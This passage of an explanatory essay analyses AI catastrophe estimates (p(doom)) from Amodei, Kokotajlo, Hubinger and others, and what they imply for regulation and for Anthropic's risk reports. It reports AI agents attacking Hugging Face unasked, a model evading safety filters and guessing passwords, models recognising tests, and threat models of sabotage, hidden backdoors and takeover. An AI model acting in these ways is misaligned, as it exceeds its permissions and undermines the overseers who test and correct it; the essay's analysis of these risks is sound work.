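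The timing of the risk also affects how long a government can wait. If the risk were a constant 1.05% a year, a rule that took two years to prepare would come too late for about 2.1 percentage points of the ten-year 10%. If no dangerous system can arrive for three years, the same delay adds no risk, provided that the rule is ready when one does. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an October 2026 interview, Hinton supported a system like the one for new drugs, in which developers prove safety before release, and thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare it. Two years from that interview is October 2028, about a year before his earliest date for AI more intelligent than humans.

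## Does the figure assume that safety efforts fall short?

A rule like the one Hinton supports would make developers put more effort into safety. Its value depends on how much the risk falls when they do, and nobody can read that from a single percentage. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may mean any of these:

- the risk if safety efforts turn out to be inadequate
- the risk if laws and company policies stay as they are
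- the risk averaged over everything that might happen, including new laws and breakthroughs in safety research

Only the average is an unconditional probability. The risk under inadequate efforts is different from the risk under present policy, though people easily confuse the two. Developers might do enough under present laws, either because they want to or because alignment proves easier than most researchers fear. "Adequate" here means roughly the effort that safety researchers ask of companies and governments, which need not remove all the risk.

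### What Amodei told CNN

Amodei came close to choosing between these readings on 12 September 2026, the Saturday after Hubinger's post. That day he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and spoke to Anderson Cooper of CNN. Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and what percentage he would put on that. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* quotes his answer at length.

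Amodei gave no percentage of his own. He said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because it was easy, but said a flat 10% "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". He now finds it more illuminating to ask which paths go well and which go badly. He said the chance of something going wrong is "very low" on the right paths but "could be even higher than" 10% on the wrong ones. He used the 10% as an example of how people talk, and probably took it from Hubinger's post.

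This is the best available clue to what he meant by the 25% he had given Axios a year earlier. He didn't mention that figure to Cooper, but it is the best known of the numbers he "used to" give, so it is most likely an average over all paths, good and bad. He named no condition for his 10% or 20% in 2023 either. Even then he didn't treat the outcome as fixed, since Fortune (2023) quotes him going on in the same sentence to say what was "incumbent on us".

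The published versions of the CNN interview punctuate one passage differently, which affects its meaning. In the Tribune's version and NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, a single sentence runs from his old way of talking to "some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high", so he could be describing the message he used to convey. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* and NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* put a full stop before "I think there's some chance", which makes it his view in September 2026. In that case, he still had an unconditional probability in mind and thought it fairly low. It would be strange to call one in four "not all that high", so he had either lowered his estimate or was speaking loosely.

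Amodei also changed Cooper's question slightly, from the death of all humans to "something going wrong", which is as vague as the outcome in his 25%. He meant the phrase broadly enough to include the wrong people controlling AI, which everyone might survive. His last warning in the answer was that if "we go too slow", "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", and the probability of things going wrong becomes "very high".

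That warning makes it harder to use his words to argue for regulation. Amodei thinks risk falls as developers become more careful, but rises again if they delay too long. He would probably see a law that stopped American companies while Chinese ones continued as a wrong path, just like an uncontrolled race.

### What he counts as the right path

In January 2026, eight months before the interview, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he believed humanity could overcome the risks "if we act decisively and carefully", and that "our odds are good". Axios reported the condition more sharply, saying he was optimistic only if AI leaders and the government were candid with people and took the threats more seriously than they did at the time. So he thought the existing level of effort was too low, but he gave no probability for what would happen if it stayed the same.

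He didn't think disaster was the natural result, either. In the same essay, he rejected the claim that "something will go wrong by default". But that passage was about autonomy risks, the danger that AI systems themselves turn against people. He listed the use of AI by terrorists and by dictators as separate risks, and he might think disaster is more likely from those.

His idea of adequate effort changed between January and September. In January it meant training models to have good values, learning to inspect their inner workings, monitoring them in use and publishing the problems, along with passing laws, starting with transparency requirements. He considered stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, with democracies keeping advanced chips from autocracies and using the resulting lead to build AI more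 carefully. By September he was writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in International Business Times' *(VIDEO) Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*).

Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) gives Amodei's two reasons for slowing AI development globally. First, AI models were doing a growing share of the work of developing the next generation of models, which could soon go beyond what human developers understand and direct. Second, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. If someone had asked Amodei for the risk "given adequate effort" in January and again in September, his two answers would have assumed different programmes of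 work.

The September essay contains his most useful statement about how the risk differs between paths. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to* (2026) quotes him as believing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk", if researchers used the time to advance alignment. An advocate of regulation needs this kind of claim with a number attached, because "greatly" could mean a drop from 25% to 5% or only to 15%.

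Amodei did explain to Cooper how the time would help. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports him saying that when developers look back at an agent's bad behaviour, they find they had mistakenly trained it in environments that encouraged cheating or hacking. With more time, they could find and remove such environments. This could plausibly prevent a repeat of a known kind of accident. But in January he had written that training probably contains a vast number of such traps, and that some may become evident only when it is too late. An extra year reduces the risk from the traps that researchers find in that year.

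He sounds unsure that the world will take the right path. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with permanent access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic can take only the first step alone. Of the other two, he told Cooper that "we may not succeed". Qubit adds that he wants the slowdown to use up no more than American companies' lead over Chinese ones. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he calls what to do if China doesn't slow down "the toughest dilemma", and explains that he is proposing to test each generation of models properly, not to stop releasing better ones.

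### How one figure divides between two paths

The law of total probability connects an overall risk with the risks on separate paths. Let a be the chance that safety efforts are adequate, L the risk if they are, and H the risk if they aren't. Then the overall risk is

P = a × L + (1 − a) × H.

Suppose Anna and Ben both put the overall risk at 25% and the chance of adequate effort at 70%. Anna believes that adequate effort would bring the risk down to 5%, so futures with adequate effort contribute 0.7 × 5%, or 3.5 percentage points, to her total. The other 21.5 points must come from the 30% of futures in which effort falls short, so she must put the risk in those futures at 21.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 72%. Ben thinks superintelligence would be dangerous even if everyone did their best, and puts the risk with adequate effort at 20%. That accounts for 14 points of his total and leaves 11 for the remaining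 futures, so he must put the risk in those at about 37%.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with adequate effort | 5% | 20% |
| Risk without it | 72% | 37% |
| Overall risk | 25% | 25% |
| What adequate effort is worth | 67 points | 17 points |

Anna and Ben would give a journalist the same p(doom). Yet a law that raised the chance of adequate effort from 70% to 90% would reduce Anna's overall risk by 13 points, to about 12%, and Ben's by only 3 points, to about 22%. In general, the law's benefit is the increase in a multiplied by the difference between H and L. The headline figure doesn't include either quantity, so an advocate has to show how much the law would raise the chance of adequate effort and how much adequate effort would reduce the risk.

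It also doesn't narrow the answer much. If the overall risk is 25% and the chance of adequate effort is 70%, the risk without adequate effort could be anywhere from 0 to 83 percentage points higher than the risk with it, even assuming that extra effort never does harm. The difference is zero if effort has no effect, since the risk is then 25% either way. It reaches 83 points if adequate effort removes the danger completely, because the entire 25% must then come from the 30% of futures in which effort is inadequate.

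Ben may be at least as worried as Anna. He thinks a 20% risk would remain even if developers did everything right, so he has less reason than she does to support a law that makes them work harder on safety, but more reason to want nobody to build superintelligence at all.

Amodei sounds more like Anna. He calls the risk on the right paths "very low" and expects a year or two of careful work to reduce it greatly. His rejection of disaster "by default" is harder to reconcile with this reading. It may mean that he puts the risk without adequate effort at no more than 50%, for all kinds of disaster together. In that case, if he puts the risk with adequate effort at 5%, his 25% implies that he gives adequate effort a chance of 56% or less. That is consistent with his statement that "we may not succeed", but a few phrases are weak evidence for it. He also wrote in January that he didn't intend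 anything in the essay to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

### Where present policy comes in

Anna's example also shows why the risk under present policy differs from the risk under inadequate efforts. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Congress will pass a strong safety law. She puts the chance of adequate effort at 90% with the law and at 50% without it, because some companies would do enough anyway. The average is the 70% she started with, and all five numbers below are her honest estimates.

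| Condition | Anna's risk |
|---|---|
| Safety efforts are inadequate | 72% |
| Congress passes no law | 38% |
| None (unconditional) | 25% |
| Congress passes the law | 12% |
| Safety efforts are adequate | 5% |

When Congress debates the law, it needs her probability of catastrophe without the law (38%) and with it (12%). The law would lower the probability by 27 points. That reduction can be larger than her p(doom) of 25% because the 25% already includes an even chance that Congress acts.

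Ord's one in ten is also an average of this kind, since it allows for humanity's response. He explained in *The Precipice* that he would have given substantially higher numbers for existential risks if he had assumed business as usual, but thought such numbers would mislead readers about how likely a catastrophe was. That is sensible for a forecast, because people do respond to dangers and a forecaster who ignores this will be wrong too often. A legislator, however, wants to know what happens if the legislature does nothing, so should assume business as usual.

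An advocate who overlooks this can count the same law twice. Suppose the advocate quotes Anna's 25%, correctly says that the law would cut the risk by about 70% (from 38% to 12%), and concludes that it would leave a risk of under 8%, when the remaining risk would be 12%. Anna's 25% already includes part of the law's benefit because she allowed for the chance that it would pass, so applying the full 70% cut to her figure counts that part twice.

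Correcting this mistake strengthens the case for passing the law, so the mistake is not a good reason to dismiss the argument. If Anna expects a law that would help, her 25% understates the risk of doing nothing, which is 38%. The law would leave more risk than the 8% the advocate claimed, but it would remove 27 points of risk rather than about 17.

The reply works only if the speaker's figure is an average and the speaker expects the law to help. Anna's 72% assumes inadequate efforts, so quoting it as the risk of passing no law makes that risk look nearly twice as high. Suppose, too, that a critic of regulation thinks the law has an even chance of passing and would slow American developers so much that it raised the risk from 20% to 30%. This critic's unconditional figure is also 25%, but it overstates the risk without the law, which the critic puts at 20%. Amodei's remark about going too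 slowly shows that someone who takes the risk seriously can hold such a view about a particular law.

### Would a high risk bring its own remedy?

Ord allows for a response to the danger. Pichai goes further and expects the response to grow with the danger, since he told Fridman that humanity would unite against a plainly high risk.

If he is right, an unconditional figure is a poor guide to how dangerous the technology is. Suppose a moderately dangerous kind of AI carries a 30% risk if nobody responds and a 5% risk if people do, and there is a 50% chance that they respond. The overall risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30%, or 17.5%. Now suppose a more dangerous kind carries a 60% risk without a response and 5% with one, but alarms people enough to raise the chance of a response to 90%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. The more dangerous technology has the lower p(doom) because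 people are more likely to respond to it. If legislators relaxed because the figure was low, the response that made it low would not happen.

The events of September 2026 give Pichai some support. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the call to slow down, and Hindustan Times quotes Altman as promising to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Their endorsements followed a real attack by AI agents and a widely read resignation, so people had seen something alarming and responded to it. But a promise is a small part of what Amodei asked for, and he told Cooper that the agreement "needs to follow up with results".

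The earlier record is less encouraging. Amodei wrote in January that concern about AI risk had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that enthusiasm about AI's opportunities was now driving many political decisions, even though the world was "considerably closer to real danger". Another of his essays, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

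People also have to notice that the risk is high, and they may not. According to Qubit, Amodei thinks the Hugging Face attack is easy to underestimate because it hurt nobody and did little damage, but he believes a much more capable swarm that went wrong in the same way could have caused catastrophic destruction. In his January essay, he writes that Anthropic had found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise during some safety tests that it was being tested. A dangerous model with this ability might behave well until after its release, so the public would see nothing to unite against before then.

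Kokotajlo's view leaves even less room for a late response. He told the radio station KLCC (2026) that once AI systems are smart enough and people have trusted them with enough power over things like data centres, factories and weapons, a loss of control "cannot be recovered from". With most technologies, governments act after the first serious accident. If Kokotajlo is right, no one could recover from the first serious accident of this kind, so people would have to unite beforehand, in response to warnings and smaller incidents.

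### What Kokotajlo's 70% might assume

In June 2024, *The New York Times* gave Kokotajlo's p(doom), the probability that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, as 70%. It did not report any assumption about safety efforts, and the 70–80% range that people now quote has no stated condition either. But he clearly thinks safety efforts matter. In April 2025, his AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings that split when the leading AI company has evidence that its best system is working against it. In one, the company races on and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and rebuilds the system more safely, and humanity survives.

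If the 70% is an average over futures with and without adequate safety efforts, he must be very pessimistic about whether efforts will be adequate or about whether adequate efforts would work. If adequate effort removed all the risk, an overall 70% would require at least a 70% chance that effort falls short. He might, for instance, give adequate effort a 25% chance and put the risk at 10% with it and 90% without it, which gives 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 90% = 70%. Or he might give adequate effort a 70% chance but put the risk at 64% with it and 84% without it, which also averages to 70%.

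*AI 2027* fits the first set of numbers better, since slowing down saves humanity in that scenario. Kokotajlo's 70% would then be largely a forecast about companies and governments. Someone who agreed with him about the technology would keep the 10% and the 90%, but if they gave adequate effort an 80% chance, their p(doom) would be 26%, almost exactly Amodei's figure. So the two men could agree on how dangerous careless development would be and how much care would help, and differ only on how likely people are to take that care. Kokotajlo's 70% may also assume that companies keep racing, in which case his unconditional figure is lower and closer to Amodei's.

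It is also unclear whether Hubinger's figure of over 10% assumes that safety efforts fall short. Fortune (2026) reports that he doesn't think Anthropic is clearly on track to find a plan for aligning superintelligence. If he expects nobody to find one before superintelligence arrives, his figure is close to his estimate of the risk without adequate safety efforts. If he expects someone to find one in time, the risk if nobody does could be far higher than his figure.

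### Does one number treat the future as fixed?

Amodei's complaint about the roll of the dice is a common objection to p(doom). Nobody can influence a fair die, so people who hear "10%" may conclude that they can only wait. In January, Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. A large unconditional number can encourage that belief even when the speaker doesn't share it.

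An outcome can depend on people's choices even when its probability is given as a single number. The commuter who was late 13.5% of the time could still decide to catch the 8:10, and her average included the days when she did. Anna's 25% likewise includes her guess about what Congress will choose, so she could give that figure even if she believed that nearly everything depends on Congress's choice.

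For most people, that single figure is also the useful one, because one person's choices barely move it. A teacher deciding whether to save for retirement can't choose between Amodei's paths, so she may as well treat the overall risk like a weather forecast. If her letter to her senator raised the chance of adequate effort by one in a million, Anna's 25% would fall by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The letter would still be worth something, because if the catastrophe killed everyone, even that small a reduction would save about 5,000 lives on average.

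Congress and the head of a leading AI company are in a different position. When Congress decides whether to pass a law, it needs to know the risk with the law and the risk without it. An average that includes somebody's guess about how Congress will vote is of little use. Amodei is right that these conditional figures are more illuminating, but he gave Cooper only "very low" and "even higher than that". Those words would fit risks of 1% and 15%, but also risks of 5% and 72%. The right path would lower the risk by 14 percentage points in the first case and 67 in the second.

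An interviewer could reasonably ask him for both numbers. The experts in the 2026 prioritization study gave estimates both with and without countermeasures.

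## Is it the risk from one company or from the whole industry?

The better and worse paths that Amodei described to Cooper are paths for the whole AI industry, and no company can choose between them alone. His 25% also covers the whole industry. Axios first reported it as the chance that "the future of AI" goes really, really badly, and he didn't break it down by company.

In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview Bloomberg released in June, Emily Chang said Amodei had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at roughly 10% to 25%, and asked whether something Anthropic built might cause it. Amodei said he certainly hoped not. He attributed the probability to the "very straightforward recipe" for the technology, the many countries and companies in the world, and the new companies that would appear "if the void isn't filled". He also said that Anthropic can't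 reduce the risk to zero, so his figure includes some risk from his own company. Chang supplied the numbers and the word "collapse", and Amodei didn't dispute them, though an online summary of the interview describes him as reaffirming the range.

The other well-known figures are also about AI in general. Hinton doesn't run an AI company. Musk does, but Cruz had asked him about killer robots regardless of who made them. Hubinger's figure is the easiest to mistake for a company's estimate of its own risk, because he works at Anthropic and wrote "we" in the same post. But Financial Express notes that the figure is his personal view, not an official Anthropic forecast, and he gave it as the probability that AI kills everyone, without specifying whose AI.

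Amodei interpreted Coxon's resignation in the same way. Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company, so Amodei told Cooper that Coxon was calling out "the dynamic of the industry as a whole", Hindustan Times reports. This is only partly fair to Coxon, who was criticising a race but named Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies racing.

### What one company adds

Suppose a fifth of the fights on a street of pubs start in one pub. If the council closes that pub and its customers drink next door instead, the street may have as many fights as before.

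The same distinction applies to AI companies. Industry-wide risk is the chance that anyone's AI causes the catastrophe. A company's causal share is the chance that its own systems would cause it. Its marginal risk is the industry-wide risk with the company minus the industry-wide risk without it.

Imagine that five equally risky companies together carry a 25% risk, and that whether one of them causes a catastrophe is independent of whether the others do. If each has a causal share of c, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is (1 − c)^5, which must equal 75%. So

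c = 1 − 0.75^(1/5) ≈ 5.6%.

This is slightly more than a fifth of 25% because the five shares overlap. In some futures, more than one company is on course to cause a catastrophe.

If one company closes and the other four carry on exactly as before, the industry-wide risk falls to 1 − (1 − c)^4, or 20.6%. The company's marginal risk is 4.4 percentage points, a little less than its share, because another company would sometimes have caused the catastrophe anyway. But the other companies would probably change. The closed company's customers and engineers would have to go somewhere, and the remaining companies might be under more or less pressure to hurry.

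| What happens without the company | Risk with it | Risk without it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other four carry on as before | 25% | 20.6% | 4.4 points |
| An equally risky newcomer takes its place | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| The other four slow down, and each one's risk falls from 5.6% to 4% | 25% | 15.1% | 9.9 points |

The company's causal share is 5.6% in every row, but its marginal risk ranges from zero to nearly twice that share, depending on how its rivals respond. To get from Amodei's 25% to Anthropic's marginal risk, you would need to know how OpenAI, Google and the rest would behave if Anthropic didn't exist, and the 25% contains no information about that.

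Independence is the weakest assumption in this example. AI companies use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's training may well exist in the others'. In the extreme case, there is a 25% chance that the shared recipe is fatally flawed, and if it is, any company that follows it for long enough will cause a catastrophe. Each company would carry a 25% risk even if it were the only one. Closing four of the five would at best delay the catastrophe, because the fifth would still be following the recipe. The truth is probably between this and full independence. Amodei's remark about the recipe suggests he thinks much of the danger is common to all developers.

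### The safer airline

In the same interview, Amodei compared Anthropic to an airline whose founders set out to make it safer than its competitors. Even if they made it ten times safer, he said, they couldn't guarantee that none of its planes would ever crash. Chang appears to have objected that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Amodei appears to have agreed that 25% was too high, and said the goal was to make the probability "much, much lower".

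"Appears" is necessary because the machine transcript mixes up the speakers, running the line about the 25% into Amodei's answer and attributing the agreement to Chang. The transcription service Cockatoo has a transcript of Bloomberg's shorter film of the interview, and there the line about the 25% is separate from his answer. That fits the reading above, since it would be odd for him to undercut his own comparison. The shorter transcript contains no reply to the objection, so someone who knows only that version might think he had none.

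He conceded the objection about the plane. His remark about the void, that others would build the technology anyway, was an earlier reply to a different question, whether Anthropic might cause the collapse.

Amodei and Chang were also talking about different quantities. The airline in Amodei's analogy stood for one company, and he was describing the share of the risk that company causes. Chang then applied 25%, the risk from all the companies together, to a single plane. If Anthropic alone carried a 25% risk, the industry-wide figure would be higher, unless no other company added to it.

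Her objection is still a good one, because his comparison leaves out an important difference between AI and air travel. A traveller can choose the safest airline and is unharmed if another airline's plane crashes. Nobody can limit their exposure to the safest company's AI, because if any of the five companies causes human extinction, the dead will include the other four's customers and people who have never used AI.

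This limits how much one safe company can help. If one of the five companies is ten times safer than the rest, with a causal share of 0.56%, the industry-wide risk is about 21%, compared with 25% if that company were as risky as the others.

Amodei also made a claim about marginal risk, saying that Anthropic's actions lower the overall probability "a lot more than we raise it". This could be true. If an ordinary, careless newcomer would otherwise have taken the safe company's place, the overall risk would be 25% without the safe company and 21% with it, so its marginal risk is minus four points. But an equally safe company could also raise the overall risk. If nobody would have replaced it, and its presence makes the other four companies hurry, raising each one's risk from 4% to 5.6%, the overall risk would be 15% without it and 21% with it. It would add about six points, more than ten times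 the risk from its own systems, although those were by far the safest in the industry.

He is optimistic because of what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful and successful company gets its rivals to follow its example. His example was Google's AI researchers, who took up interpretability, the study of how models work internally, after Anthropic did. He thinks that once most of the industry behaves well, the companies he trusts less will have to follow. Coxon saw an ordinary race, in which each company is afraid to slow down because a rival could continue. Both effects could easily exist together, with rivals copying Anthropic's safety research and also hurrying to match its products. Nobody can observe how the industry would behave without Anthropic to find out which effect is larger, so his claim is a judgment, like the 25%.

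### If others would build it anyway

Amodei made the argument from replacement more directly when Chang asked why a government should let a private company control something so powerful. He said that he would not have chosen this situation, but that the technology is valuable and can be built, and that America's adversaries are building it, so "it's going to get built".

This argument is relevant to a company deciding whether to continue. Withdrawing would remove only the company's marginal risk, which is zero if somebody equally dangerous would replace it at once. A company that expects a more careless replacement even has a reason to stay. People don't always accept this kind of excuse. A man who sells a stolen gun, for example, can't defend himself by proving that the buyer would have found another seller. But someone who cares only about the chance of catastrophe should take the argument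 seriously.

This argument is weakest for the company in the lead. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality". If so, rivals would have needed time to reach the same capability, and he wrote three months later that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He might reply that the delay would do little good if a less careful company then took the lead. That may be true, but it is a narrower argument than "it's going to get built". It requires Anthropic to be so much better a leader than the second-place company that keeping it in front does more good than the delay would.

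The argument doesn't work against a rule that applies to every company. A fisherman may be right that if he leaves the last cod in the sea, another boat will catch it. He can reasonably keep fishing while there is no quota, but the other boat gives him no reason to oppose a quota that applies to both. Similarly, if a law stops all five companies from releasing a dangerous model, none of them can release one in another's place. One of the best reasons for such a law is that no company can reduce the risk by stopping alone.

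Amodei seems to accept this. In January 2026, he recommended limited rules while people learned whether there was evidence for stronger ones. By June he wanted stronger rules, and he told Chang that governments should require developers to test and audit their models before release. In Cockatoo's transcript, he connects his change of view to what he had seen of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had held it back from the public. NDTV reports that he also favours mandatory independent testing and government powers to block risky AI.

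His account of Mythos shows how much a company's caution can depend on its market position. He said that holding the model back had hurt Anthropic's business "enormously", and that a company that wasn't in the lead would find it very hard to do the same. A company in third place might judge a model just as dangerous and release it anyway.

### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks, now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has rewritten the policy twice since the original of September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), and the third version took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the industry, then covers the company's own safety roadmap, its published risk reports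 and outside review of them.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, distinguishes the policy's industry-wide recommendations from the measures Anthropic commits to alone. The recommendations are the steps Anthropic believes the whole frontier industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. For example, the developer of a sufficiently capable model should present a strong case that the model won't make catastrophic harm "significantly more likely". Anthropic promises to promote these recommendations, but not to follow them unconditionally or alone. According to GovAI, the previous version of the policy presented some of them as Anthropic's own commitments.

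Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He predicted that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but argued that the commitments had never been as hard as they looked. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

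That reply is accurate about the old text, but it doesn't remove the objection. A promise that a company can withdraw still has some force, because withdrawing it is embarrassing and employees may resign over it. When the promise becomes a recommendation to the industry, the company can fall short of it without breaking its word. But if rivals would have overtaken Anthropic, keeping the old promise might not have made anyone safer. Which side is right depends again on marginal risk, which here is how much danger Anthropic's restraint would have removed after everyone else had responded to it.

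The change does make the policy a more accurate guide to what one company can achieve. Anthropic is in effect saying that its own measures, even if carried out well, are not enough to keep the industry-wide risk low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the separate section of recommendations and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A legislator who wants to know what Anthropic thinks a law should require could start with the recommendations, although the company may not want everything it considers necessary for safety to be enforced by law.

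A law that refers to harm becoming "significantly more likely" would need to specify the baseline for comparison. If a developer may compare the world with its model to one where rivals offer equally dangerous models, it is arguing about marginal risk, and all five companies in the example could pass. Each could truthfully show that a newcomer would replace it and that its own activities therefore add no risk, even though the five together would still carry a 25% risk. To avoid this, a regulator would have to ask each developer about the risk from its own systems and not accept a rival's carelessness as a defence.

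### A rule for all developers

Since the figures describe the risk from everyone's AI, they support rules that apply to everyone who builds it. To see how much this matters with the five companies, suppose a regulator can require safety work that halves a company's causal share.

| Companies the rule covers | Industry-wide risk |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| One | 22.8% |
| Four | 15.7% |
| All five | 13.2% |

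Applying a rule to one company lowers the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points, and by less once its rivals take advantage of the restriction, while applying the same rule to all five companies lowers it by nearly twelve.

The figures give no reason to single out Anthropic for stricter rules. Amodei's 25% applies as much to Google, whose head gave no number, as to Anthropic. If legislators treated a high estimate as an admission that the executive's own company was dangerous, they would put the heaviest burden on the company with the most worried chief executive, which might well be safer than average. They may still have good reasons to be stricter with a particular developer, but those reasons have to come from evidence about that developer, such as a model with unusual capabilities or a record of accidents.

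Also, no single legislature can regulate "all developers." Congress can bind American companies, but Amodei traced the risk to many countries as well as many companies, which makes the argument from replacement somewhat stronger again. If the rule covers four of the five companies and the fifth is abroad, the table gives a total risk of 15.7%, assuming the foreign company carries on as before. If that company instead won the others' customers, hurried to take the lead and tripled its own risk to about 17%, the total would be nearly 26%, slightly higher than without the rule.

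That is a reason to seek agreements between governments and to check how quickly a foreign developer could catch up. It isn't a general argument against national rules, because the foreign company would have to become about three times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. If its risk only doubled, to about 11%, the total would still fall to roughly 21%. An opponent of a national law therefore has to show that the law would make the foreign developer much more dangerous, not just that someone abroad would continue.

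## What do developers say about the risk of the model they are releasing?

Along with his figure of over 10%, Hubinger gave a second estimate that attracted much less attention. According to Fox LA, he wrote that the risk from present models is low, "as we say in our latest Risk Report". The 10% figure is his own, but his employer, Anthropic, also describes the present risk as low. Hubinger was an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which tried out the format on the models of summer 2025.

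Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document about the most serious risks from its models. A system card accompanies each new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A Risk Report comes out less often and covers all the company's models together. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (the danger that a model acts against what people intend) as "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July. Three weeks later, it rated this risk "low" in its August Risk Report.

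### What "very low" refers to

Anthropic's rating covers the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems, which people rely on heavily, will act in a way that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. This is a different event from human extinction. A model could raise those odds without hurting anyone itself, for example by hiding a flaw in the code for its successor or quietly spoiling the results of safety research, and the disaster might come years later through another model. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 also excludes threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central part, so that rating doesn't cover a terrorist who asks a model for help.

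| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model | very low, after a correction |
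| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | All models up to mid-July, including the unreleased "Model 2" | low |

Anthropic attaches no percentage to these words, and no developer seems to have published a probability of catastrophe for a named model. "Low" is clearly worse than "very low", but it could mean one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Anthropic originally called the risk "low" in the June card's summary, then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the card (Anthropic, 2026). This was probably a drafting slip, but it would have been easier to notice if the risk had been given as 1% in the summary and 0.1% in the body.

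The wording can also stay the same when the risk changes. "Very low" stayed in place from October 2025 to July 2026, although Anthropic acknowledged in April that Mythos Preview carried more risk than its predecessors. It said this even though it considered the model the best-aligned it had made. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that a more capable model can do more harm when it fails. Risk can therefore rise even if failures become rarer.

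### How Anthropic reaches the rating

Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low, mostly by comparing the model with Fable 5, which already had that rating. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and behaved no worse in tests, and that its ability to act covertly gave no new reason for doubt.

Some of the evidence came from employees who used the model before its release. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to get into a service illegitimately. In one case, an early version accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic interprets such cases as attempts to finish the user's task, and found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. It also found that Opus 5 often recognised when it was being tested, though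 less often than some other recent models. Anthropic judged that this probably hadn't undermined the overall result.

An argument by comparison depends on the judgment about the earlier models. The August Risk Report contains a fuller argument, which the blogger thezvi goes through claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic divides misalignment into known kinds, unknown kinds that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular situations. For each, it considers how likely the problem is to exist, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm nobody would prevent. It multiplies the three to get the risk from that kind, then adds the products to get the total.

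The numbers below are invented, and they treat the harm as a single catastrophe, so that every entry is a probability.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened | Chance that nobody intervenes in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001% |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 0.005% |
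| Unknown, in particular situations | 5% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.001% |

The total is 0.007%. Anthropic calls severe misalignment that is widespread and unknown "very unlikely", and the table uses 0.1% for this. A probability of 1% is also a fair reading of the phrase, and it would raise the total to 0.052%, more than seven times as much.

Much of the argument also depends on the claim that present models are unlikely to be good at working against their developers without leaving traces. If a model could do that, Anthropic's failure to find sabotage would be weak evidence that there is none. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that several of its other claims fail if this one is wrong. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he is less satisfied with the list of eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, from backdoors in code to interference with government decisions.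 He argues that addressing the dangers Anthropic thought of is little evidence of safety from those it missed.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic raised its risk rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to thezvi, the separate claims in the Risk Report still supported "very low", but the company chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. The new rating therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had measured a more dangerous model. The Risk Report covers events only up to 15 July, nine days before the release of Opus 5.

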